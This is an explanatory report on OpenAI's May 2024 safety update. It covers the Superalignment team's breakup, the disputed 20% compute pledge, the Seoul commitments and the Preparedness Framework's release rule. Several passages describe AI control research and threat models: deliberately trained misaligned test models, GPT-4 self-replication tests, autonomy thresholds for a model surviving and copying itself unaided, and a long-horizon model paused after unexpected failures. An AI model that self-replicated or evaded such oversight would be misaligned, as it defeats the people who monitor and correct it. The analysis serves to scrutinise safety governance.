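# OpenAI's May 2024 "safety update" post: the ten practices, the release rule and what followed

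## The resignations and the Seoul summit

On 21 May 2024, OpenAI published a short web post titled "OpenAI safety update", which listed ten safety practices the company said it already followed (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI offered the list as part of the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on AI safety that opened that day.

In the week before the May 2024 post, OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of alignment both resigned, the company broke up the research team they led, and the head of alignment, Jan Leike, publicly accused it of neglecting safety. Readers have commonly taken the post as an answer to Leike. But it doesn't name him, and the Seoul summit was reason enough to publish something, so that interpretation needs checking against the order of events.

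### The Superalignment team

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) defines alignment as the effort to make AI programs share the goals of the people who use them. A standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rated highly. It works only as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, argued that raters would be unable to do this for "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people. They thought such AI could arrive within the decade and wrote that nobody yet had a way of controlling it.

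OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, with the two men in charge, to solve the core technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work on aligning stronger systems. This required a way to train a model on tasks that people find hard to judge, with AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems. The team also needed automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

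All this takes a lot of compute, and the company promised to set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and added that it expected "many teams to contribute", a phrase that became important a year later.

### From the GPT-4o launch to the post

On Monday 13 May, OpenAI announced GPT‑4o, a new flagship model that takes in and produces text, audio and images (*Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024). The next day Sutskever said he was leaving after almost a decade. He did not cite safety as a reason, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a single system as capable as a person) that was "both safe and beneficial". Within hours, Leike also announced his departure, writing "I resigned".

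Accounts of the resignation dates differ. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates Leike's "I resigned" post to 15 May. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, has Leike resigning on Friday 17 May, two days after Sutskever. But *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), published early on the morning of Wednesday 15 May, quotes "I resigned" as a Tuesday post. This rules out Friday and makes 14 May the best date for both announcements. Leike posted a longer thread on the Friday, describing the day before as his last at the company, and Kahn probably took the date of that thread as the date of the resignation.

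Others had left before them. Hetzner lists Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April after losing confidence in the company; William Saunders, who left earlier in the year; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information.

News of the team's end came on 17 May. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), the company described the change as integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a separate unit. OpenAI told Axios that this had begun "weeks ago", which would put its start before the leaders left. Kahn reports that after Leike's resignation, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts could be true if a gradual merger ended in an abrupt announcement. People disagree about whether dispersing safety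 staff is bad for safety. Google and Meta had also dispersed theirs, on the ground that the work should happen throughout a company. Critics answered that only a dedicated team reliably gets resources and a say in decisions.

Leike posted his thread the same Friday. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. In the most quoted line, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In a passage that Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes at length, he also wrote that much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, adversarial robustness (a model's resistance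 to deliberate attacks) and societal impact. Several of these topics appear among the ten practices OpenAI published four days later, but any AI company would list them when describing its safety work, so the overlap is weak evidence that anyone wrote the post with Leike in mind.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer post within a couple of days. Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted it on Saturday 18 May, signed "Sam and Greg". They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI, and had been laying the foundations for releasing increasingly capable systems safely, as with its earlier model GPT-4. They also wrote that the future would be harder than the past, and that safety work had to improve to match the stakes of each new model. They said the company had adopted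 its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules on catastrophic risks, to help do this. They came closest to a commitment when they said that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

Kahn read the note as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on controlling future ones. That is a fair reading of its emphasis, although Altman and Brockman did say they still had to work out how to supervise systems too capable for people to check. They did not address Leike's charge about compute, which was the easiest of his charges to verify.

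In their note, Altman and Brockman wrote that they were responding to questions raised by Leike's departure, so the promised reply had already appeared three days before the May 2024 post. The dispute may still have influenced the post's wording. Its sentence "This work has always happened across OpenAI" fits closely with the reason the company had just given for dissolving the team.

A second scandal broke the same week, over the contracts OpenAI gave departing staff. According to reporting by the news site Vox, summarised in IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024), the contracts barred former employees from criticising the company for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Altman said he had not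 known of the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed", and had never enforced it. Gizmodo reported that documents later leaked to Vox showed Altman and other executives signing papers with such terms, which cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. On 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company released most former employees from the agreements and told them it would not cancel their vested equity.

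Because of the contracts, silence or praise from people who left OpenAI before that date is weak evidence. The contracts also help explain why the people who talked to journalists about compute did so anonymously.

### The 20% pledge

Kahn's article appeared on the morning of 21 May, the same day as the post. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's share was always far less than 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.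 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever voting in favour, fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with the standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different causes. OpenAI may have meant the pledge when it made it if the shortage came mainly from the boardroom fight, but if the shortage existed from the first quarter,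 the company made the pledge without ever budgeting for it.

Nobody had told the team how to count the 20%, either. One source gave Kahn three possible readings: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If C is the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team could have expected 0.2C, 0.05C or as little as 0.01C in the first year, a twentyfold range. C was also fixed, while OpenAI's total compute was growing. If the total had doubled every year (an invented rate, for illustration), it would have reached 16C after four years, and 20% of C would have been 1.25% of the total. The pledge was always smaller than "a fifth of OpenAI's computing power", as many people remember it.

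On the back-loaded reading, OpenAI had until mid-2027 to deliver, so no one could have shown in May 2024 that it had broken the literal terms of its promise. That is a weak defence for a company that had called the problem urgent and then refused requests from the team it had chosen. The best evidence from a named witness comes from Saunders (2024), a former member of the team, who told a US Senate committee in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many of its main researchers had quit "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

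By then OpenAI had restated the promise in a looser form. On 22 July, five senators wrote to Altman asking whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" (US Senate, 2024). Their phrasing was broader than the original promise, which covered only compute secured by July 2023 and only the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI accepted the broader version, with its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replying that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). On 1 August Altman wrote in a post of "at least 20%" for "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its*, 2024).

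The wording of the 2023 announcement gives this some support. It assigned the compute to a problem that many teams were expected to work on, and never reserved the full 20% for the Superalignment team. But it introduced the team and the compute in a single sentence, as one effort. "Safety efforts" can also include routine work on current products, which the announcement had expressly treated as separate. Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much compute safety work had received so far. Outsiders cannot check the wider pledge without that figure and a definition of what counts.

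The New Yorker first reported the team's own share of compute in April 2026, in an investigation that drew on internal documents. According to Tech Brew, the magazine found that the team had received around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. This agrees with what Kahn's sources said two years earlier, though the two investigations may have relied on some of the same people. It also matches the leanest reading that Kahn's source had described, in which the team would get almost nothing in the early years and more in later years, by which time the team no longer existed.

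### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The summit was the post's official occasion. On the summit's opening day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among the 16. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined later. The commitments are voluntary, and their text contains no penalty for a company that ignores them.

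The Seoul commitments apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which sets out three outcomes. Companies are to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be suitably open about it with outsiders, including governments.

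Most of the detail concerns risk management. Each company sets thresholds at which it would regard a severe risk as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. One threshold might be a model giving an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. The company has to explain how it chose the thresholds, give concrete examples, and define them clearly enough for someone to tell whether a model has crossed one. It checks its models against the thresholds before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. It continues to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below them.

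That is a strong promise on paper, since it covers building a model as well as releasing it. But the company picks the thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. It may also withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Signatories also undertake to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out their commitments, which reads awkwardly after the events of the previous week.

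The firmest obligation was for every signatory to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. OpenAI had already adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, presented the commitments as a step towards wider use of similar practices.

At the summit, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was more guarded. He welcomed the promises but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. There was already reason to doubt voluntary pledges. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed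 access.

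## The ten practices and what the post left out

OpenAI began the May 2024 post by calling its models "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety". After a few lines welcoming the Seoul commitments, it listed "10 practices we actively use and improve upon". The news site Semafor mistakenly described the list at the time as "10 fresh safety commitments". The list mostly describes what OpenAI said it was already doing, so its accuracy depends on the company's practices at the time, not on whether it later kept a promise. The one clear promise in the list about future conduct is the rule on when OpenAI will release a model. Most of the post's other promises come in a short paragraph after the list.

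The ten items run to about 840 words. Sorted by the kind of harm or work they mainly concern, they divide roughly like this:

| Subject | Items in the list | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of current products | Abuse monitoring, child protection, elections | 295 | 35% |
| Training and general model behaviour | Alignment and safety research, "systematic approach" | 155 | 18% |
| Catastrophic risk | Testing before release, decision-making and board oversight | 145 | 17% |
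| Policy work | Impact assessment, work with governments | 135 | 16% |
| Security | Security and access control | 110 | 13% |

Some items fit in two rows. The impact assessment item, for instance, mentions early work on measuring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from AI. Even if that clause were counted in the catastrophic-risk row, misuse of current products would still get almost twice as much space as catastrophic risk.

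### Misuse of current products

OpenAI runs special moderation models alongside its general-purpose ones to detect abuse. It also uses GPT-4 to help write content policies and make moderation decisions, which speeds up policy revisions and reduces how much abusive material human moderators see. As evidence of its monitoring, OpenAI cited a joint disclosure with Microsoft about state actors abusing its technology. The disclosure can be checked and shows that the monitoring caught some abuse, but not how much went undetected.

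The checkable fact about child protection is OpenAI's 2023 partnership with Thorn, a non-profit that makes a detection tool called Safer. OpenAI uses Safer to detect child sexual abuse material that users try to upload to its image tools, and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US. OpenAI didn't say how many reports it had made. The arrangement covers only what users upload. For material the models might produce, the company referred to "strong default guardrails" in ChatGPT and in DALL·E, its image generator.

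The election item contains the most facts. OpenAI had introduced a tool for recognising images made by DALL·E 3, and ChatGPT now sent users in the US and Europe to official voting information. The company supported a US Senate bill to ban misleading AI-generated content in political advertising. It had also begun adding C2PA metadata, a record of a file's origin, to DALL·E 3 images, and had joined the steering committee of the body behind that standard. The post misnamed that body as the "Content Authenticity Initiative", which is a separate organisation. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit, uses the correct name, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It describes the metadata as useful when "retained by non-adversarial users", but someone faking a photograph of a candidate can strip it out.

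Even so, OpenAI had made progress here since its update for the UK's Bletchley Park summit, when it said it was still testing its image-recognition tool internally (OpenAI, 2023).

### Model behaviour, catastrophic risk and security

In the item on alignment and safety research, OpenAI wrote that its models "have become significantly safer over time" but gave no measurement. It credited both its research, including work on better training data written by people, and the models' growing intelligence. It argued that smarter models make fewer factual errors and are less likely to produce harmful content, even under jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

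The argument from intelligence omits the possibility that a smarter model will refuse more reliably but do more damage when it doesn't refuse. When OpenAI had testers research CBRN questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours with no loss of accuracy. The "systematic approach" is a 55-word list of measures, from early training to deployment, that contains nothing an outsider could check.

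Both items on catastrophic risk are based on the Preparedness Framework. One contains the release rule, and the other sets out who advises on a release and who decides. The only number given is the "more than 70 external experts" who helped assess GPT-4o. OpenAI used the weaknesses these experts found in earlier checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model) to build tests for later ones. The company later put the number of outside testers at more than 100, presumably because testing continued after May. Both figures measure effort, but not what the testers found or how long they had.

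The 2023 update was better than the May 2024 post because it included test results, so readers could dispute the conclusions OpenAI drew from them. OpenAI reported that outside cybersecurity experts found GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources unaided, and found them ineffective at it.

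On security, OpenAI said it served its models over the internet so that it could control access and enforce its policies. It restricted training environments and valuable algorithmic secrets to staff who needed them, and had both its own staff and hired outsiders try to break in. It also ran a bug bounty, which pays members of the public who report flaws, and funded outside security researchers. The post left out the sums, which OpenAI had published seven months earlier as $200 to $20,000 per bug and $1 million for the research grants. It also didn't mention model weights, the files that contain a trained model, although OpenAI had expressly promised to protect them in the earlier update. The company was still exploring "confidential computing" for AI chips, which keeps data protected while the chip is working on it.

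The policy items are the hardest to test. OpenAI called its impact research "widely influential", citing the CBRN work, a study of which occupations language models might affect, and work with outside experts on influence operations. This research is publicly available. In the item on governments, OpenAI mentioned helping to pilot outside checks on AI systems but named no government or pilot.

After the list, OpenAI said it would need to make its security "resilient to sophisticated state actor attacks", add time for safety testing before major launches, and share more "in the coming weeks".

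### The missing team

In his thread, Leike named eight areas that needed more of the company's effort: security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness, superalignment, confidentiality and societal impact. Most have an obvious counterpart in the post, though "safety" is broad enough to match any of the practices. The security item also covers confidentiality, through its restrictions on algorithmic secrets. The research on jailbreaks is work on adversarial robustness, and the studies of jobs and influence operations concern societal impact.

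The post doesn't mention the Superalignment team or its compute pledge, and none of the ten practices describes research on controlling far more capable future systems. The closest it comes is a phrase in the introduction, where OpenAI wrote of investing in safety for today's models and for "the far more capable systems we expect in the future".

In the post, "monitoring" mostly means watching users for abuse. Leike may well have used the word to include automated searches for bad behaviour in the models themselves, since those had been part of the Superalignment team's plan.

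Seven months earlier, OpenAI had given this work a prominent place in its 2023 update. It wrote that controlling AI much smarter than people would take "scientific breakthroughs", and presented Superalignment as one of two new teams it had created to pursue them. It named Sutskever and Leike as the team's leaders and repeated the main points of the July announcement, including the four-year goal and the 20% pledge. It also described a joint OpenAI-Microsoft Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of models above a certain capability. The May 2024 post doesn't mention that board either.

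The omission is partly understandable, because the team no longer existed by 21 May and OpenAI could hardly list it among its current practices. But the company had said that the work would continue elsewhere, and the pledge was for compute, which it could still provide without the team. OpenAI could have explained in two sentences where the research had gone and what would happen to the 20%.

OpenAI left the pledge out again in its February 2025 Paris update, six months after Altman had publicly restated it.

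### Whether OpenAI was replying to Leike

The idea is plausible mainly because of the timing. The overlap of topics adds little support, because OpenAI's 2023 update also covered security, monitoring, preparedness, adversarial testing and societal risk, and it appeared while Leike was still running his team.

The closing paragraph is better evidence. In it, OpenAI discussed its "next frontier model", put security first among the things it had to improve, and conceded that "we and the field have a hard problem to solve". Leike had written about "the next generations of models", also put security first, and called the problems "quite hard to get right". The introduction also echoes Altman and Brockman's earlier reply to him. Their note, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *OpenAI: Exodus*, mentions "safety research targeting different timescales", and the post refers to safety "across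 multiple time horizons". Whoever wrote the post had probably read the exchange, or was at least working from the same company line.

Semafor mentioned the ten practices in a paragraph about the departures. The following week, a report on Nordot, a news aggregator, covered both the "safety update" and the disbanding of the team, but connected the update with the summit. Neither reported anyone at OpenAI saying that the criticism had prompted the post, so the coverage offers little evidence of why the company wrote it.

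OpenAI published an update for each of the three summits, which counts against the idea. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies, including OpenAI, set out their policies in October 2023 at the request of Britain's Technology Secretary. OpenAI introduced its own update as "part of our contributions to the Summit", and used almost the same wording for Seoul. The later Paris update links to the May 2024 post in its passage on security. Of the three updates, only the Seoul one followed a public resignation by OpenAI's head of alignment.

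The parallel is imperfect, because the 2023 update answered a minister's request and OpenAI may have had more freedom to choose what to include for Seoul. But the summit is enough to explain why OpenAI published the post and why it did so that Tuesday. The quarrel with Leike may explain a few phrases and perhaps, in part, the omission of Superalignment, but the evidence doesn't show that the whole post was a reply to him.

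### The reception, and the case for learning from use

Few people seem to have noticed the post. Transformer, a weekly AI policy newsletter, didn't mention the ten practices in its 24 May issue, though it covered the summit in detail, as well as the exit contracts, the compute dispute and the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. On the day OpenAI published the post, Altman was at a Microsoft conference in Seattle. *OpenAI says AI is 'safe enough' as scandals raise concerns* (2024) quotes him telling developers that people generally considered GPT-4 "safe enough for a wide variety of uses". The article mentions Leike's criticism but not the post.

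Critics who did read the post, and who worried mainly about extinction or loss of control, complained that most of it concerned other things and that what it said about those risks was thin. They were right about how little space those risks got but less right about the importance of that part, because the release rule takes up only one sentence and would, if followed, constrain OpenAI more than anything else in the list.

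The law professor Salib (2024) judged OpenAI more harshly the next day in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. He doesn't discuss the post and argues instead from the departures. For someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic, he wrote, OpenAI was arguably the best place to work on the problem, so leaving made sense only if the company had given up on it. If the team had simply become obsolete, he argued, Sutskever and Leike could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable. He also didn't accept that OpenAI had honestly changed its mind about the danger, because he thought ten months was too short to justify scrapping the team.

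Salib doesn't discuss the possibility that OpenAI may still have taken the danger seriously but come to prefer a different way of dealing with it. OpenAI had argued in 2023 that there are "limits to what anyone can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. Under this approach, a developer releases a model with safeguards, watches what goes wrong, and applies what it learns to the next one.

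OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. The only way to practice for that was to treat weak systems with extreme caution, so OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which would teach it how to make the next one safe. On this view, catching abuse of ChatGPT is practice for catching abuse of later systems, so the space that the post gives to current products is no sign that OpenAI was neglecting future ones.

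The case for gradual release then depends on whether the next system will fail in ways that resemble the present one's failures. OpenAI had founded the Superalignment team on the expectation that, at some point, a new system would fail differently. Experience with models whose answers people can judge is a poor guide to what happens once people can't judge them. Mowshowitz made a version of this objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supported gradual release for now, but only if a company also uses it "to figure out when to stop". He thought a jump in ability could defeat existing safety methods while making their failure more dangerous.

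OpenAI accepted part of this in 2023, when it wrote that the balance of benefits and harms might shift, in which case it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". Apart from the release rule, the May 2024 post does not indicate what would count as such a shift.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, has also disputed the company's account of its past, accusing it of rewriting the history of GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). According to Fortune, OpenAI released a partial version first and the full model months later. That looks much more like gradual release than the excessive caution OpenAI now says it has outgrown.

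Later experience has given the company's argument some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, used what it had seen to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited use. It concluded that gradual deployment works. The episode does show that use can reveal failures that tests miss, and that OpenAI stopped when it needed to. But this was limited use inside the company, where withdrawing a model is far easier than after a public launch.

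OpenAI also needs time between releases to learn from each one. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

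## The release rule and who decides

The release rule in the May 2024 post is a one-sentence summary of a longer rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, and it doesn't quite match the original. The framework deals only with catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people.

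### How the framework grades a model

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, gather resources and improve itself without human help). A model receives one of four levels in each category. A model rated Low adds little to what people can already do. The table gives simplified definitions of the other three levels, since most of the High and Critical levels have more than one.

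| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example twice as fast | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended systems unaided | Finds and exploits flaws of every severity in all software, unaided |
| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningful help with a known threat | Gives people with basic training that help | Gives anyone that help |
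| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing or conversation | Matches someone able to sway a whole country | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources | Does open-ended research work that leads towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, or does AI research with no human help |

OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to revise them. They were also vague enough for careful readers to apply them differently. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz guessed in December 2023 that GPT-4 would score Medium for cybersecurity and Low for persuasion. Five months later, OpenAI rated the newer GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity and Medium for persuasion. GPT-4o was presumably no worse at hacking than GPT-4, so Mowshowitz and OpenAI probably interpreted the cybersecurity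 threshold differently.

Testers score each model twice. For the pre-mitigation score, they test it without safeguards and try to produce the worst case they know of, using tailored prompts and versions of the model trained for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, they repeat the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI said it would test before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. A model's overall level is its highest level in any category.

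Under the framework, OpenAI may release a model only if its post-mitigation score is Medium or below, and may develop it further only if the score is High or below. The May 2024 post gives only the release limit, a significant omission because the development limit is the part of the framework that could stop OpenAI from building a model.

If a model's pre-mitigation score is High, OpenAI has to strengthen its security so that nobody can steal the model and run it without the safeguards. If the score is Critical, OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that the model won't start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly tells it to.

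Forecasts can trigger the same limits. In one of the framework's example scenarios, testers find a better way of prompting and project that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI must then stop training that model until it has safeguards that will keep the score at High or below. This partly answers Mowshowitz's objection that a company that stops only on reaching Critical has already built the dangerous system. But he also wanted OpenAI to stop whenever further training might make a model Critical before safeguards are applied. The framework allows training to continue past that point if OpenAI believes the safeguards will work, and a mistake in that judgment could cause severe harm.

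The framework also leaves unclear how some safeguards could change a score, because the levels mostly describe what a model can do. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes what testers can get out of it, so retesting can detect the difference. But OpenAI also listed restricting a model to trusted users as a potentially effective safeguard, and that doesn't change the model. Someone has to judge how much having fewer, vetted users lowers the risk, and the framework gives no method for doing so.

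### The dispute over "Medium"

In the May 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that it won't release a model that "crosses a 'Medium' risk threshold" until its safeguards "bring the post-mitigation score back to 'Medium'". In the framework, a threshold is the point where a level begins, so a model crosses the Medium threshold when it moves up from Low to Medium. But under the framework, OpenAI delays a release only once a model reaches the High threshold.

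Suppose a model scores Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else, both before and after safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI can release it immediately. Under a literal reading of the post, the model has crossed the Medium threshold, so OpenAI must hold it until safeguards bring it back to Medium. Since it is already at Medium, either the hold has no effect or OpenAI must add safeguards that don't need to lower the score.

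Model B scores High for cybersecurity before safeguards and Medium afterwards. Under the framework, OpenAI must hold Model B until the safeguards are in place and may then release it. The post's rule leads to the same result, because High is past the Medium threshold and the safeguards bring the score back to Medium.

The two texts therefore conflict only over models like A. One critic argued publicly that OpenAI had misstated its own rule and must have meant "High". On this view, the mistake mattered because readers of the post would think OpenAI's precautions began at Medium, when the framework let it release a model just short of High with no safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Mowshowitz had described a model that might fall into that gap. It would let many more people carry out serious cyberattacks, but it would stay below High because it needed repeated human help. He thought releasing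 such a model was not obviously responsible.

The reply was that OpenAI meant "at most Medium". On that reading, a model crosses the limit only by scoring above Medium, and the post agrees with the framework about both Model A and Model B. The second half of the post's sentence supports this reading, because safeguards can only bring a score "back to" Medium if it was higher before. Later descriptions of the rule support it too. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) gave the limit as a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below, and Fortune (2025) described the old rule as a ban on releasing anything above "medium risk".

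This reply is convincing about what OpenAI meant, but the sentence is still inaccurate. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on that model, OpenAI used the disputed phrase in the critic's sense, writing that GPT-4o's persuasive abilities "marginally cross into our medium risk threshold from low risk". It also stated the release rule correctly there, as applying to a model that "passes a high risk threshold". Yet in a tweet that summer, OpenAI repeated the May wording without the part about returning to Medium, the best clue to what it meant.

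*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a newsletter article about the framework, also misstated the rule. It reported that a score of High before safeguards, or Medium after them, would prevent a release. Under that version, OpenAI could release neither Model A nor Model B. The wording in OpenAI's post was most likely an honest mistake, as the critic also thought, because OpenAI had little to gain from misstating a rule that anyone could look up.

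### The chain of decision

The rule leaves so much to judgement that its strictness depends on the people who apply it. The process starts with the Preparedness team, which runs the tests, keeps the Scorecard up to date and sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. It also gathers proposals for safeguards from other teams, and OpenAI gave Safety Systems, Security, Policy Research and Superalignment as examples. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team by the time of the May 2024 post. The framework didn't require that team, since the four were only examples, but the Preparedness team lost its most obvious source of advice on models that might act against their developers' wishes.

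The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. Leadership appoints the members and the chair in consultation with the board, and membership rotates every year. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. OpenAI asked the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while not compromising safety" and to treat a pause in development or deployment as the last resort.

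The chief executive or a designee then decides. The board automatically receives the documents and can reverse the decision or order a different course.

OpenAI added in a parenthesis that leadership can also make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". This would let a chief executive approve a release before the group had finished its review. It would also stop the group from delaying an emergency shutdown, which is a sensible aim, but the framework already had a fast track for urgent risks.

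Mowshowitz welcomed the board's power to reverse decisions because it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive, which they had tried the month before, but he doubted that they would always feel free to use it. He objected mainly that nobody below the board could block a release. He would have required the Preparedness team, the advisory group, leadership and the board all to approve any potentially risky release. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise but not veto. Four vetoes would slow the company down and might sometimes stop a harmless product, but the comparison is still a good one, because anyone who found a problem at OpenAI would have to persuade an executive who also had a launch date to meet.

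The May 2024 post describes the decision chain correctly but incompletely. It says that the advisory group makes recommendations before deployment and leadership decides, with the board "exercising oversight". That phrase understates the board's power, since the board can also overturn a decision. The post also omits that leadership can act without the advisory group, so a reader would assume that the group reviews every release.

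### GPT-4o as a test case

GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched eight days before the post, was the first major model to go through this process. On the launch page, OpenAI wrote that the model "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories". If the scores were right, OpenAI was free to release it. But "not above Medium" could mean anything from four Lows to four Mediums, and critics complained that OpenAI had not published the Scorecard, which would have shown the score in each category.

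They regarded publication as an explicit commitment, which goes a little further than the framework's text. In the framework, OpenAI promised to maintain a frequently updated Scorecard and to make reports and decisions visible to the board and within the company, but it did not expressly promise to show the Scorecard to the public. The complaint was still reasonable, because OpenAI was using the framework to reassure outsiders and could have published a table of eight one-word scores with almost no effort.

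The launch page now includes such a table, marked "Updated May 8, 2024". It shows Medium for persuasion, both before and after safeguards, and Low for the other three categories. Critics were still asking for these scores that summer, so OpenAI probably added the table well after the launch and kept the date of the original assessment.

GPT-4o was therefore a real example of Model A. Its persuasion score was Medium before safeguards and stayed Medium after them, and the framework didn't require OpenAI to lower it. If OpenAI had meant the May 2024 post literally, its newest product would already have triggered the rule it was announcing.

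OpenAI published the evidence behind the scores in the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating the model "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for the rest, so leadership had not bypassed the group. The persuasion score came from comparing GPT-4o's articles and chatbots on political topics with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, just enough for Medium under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance.

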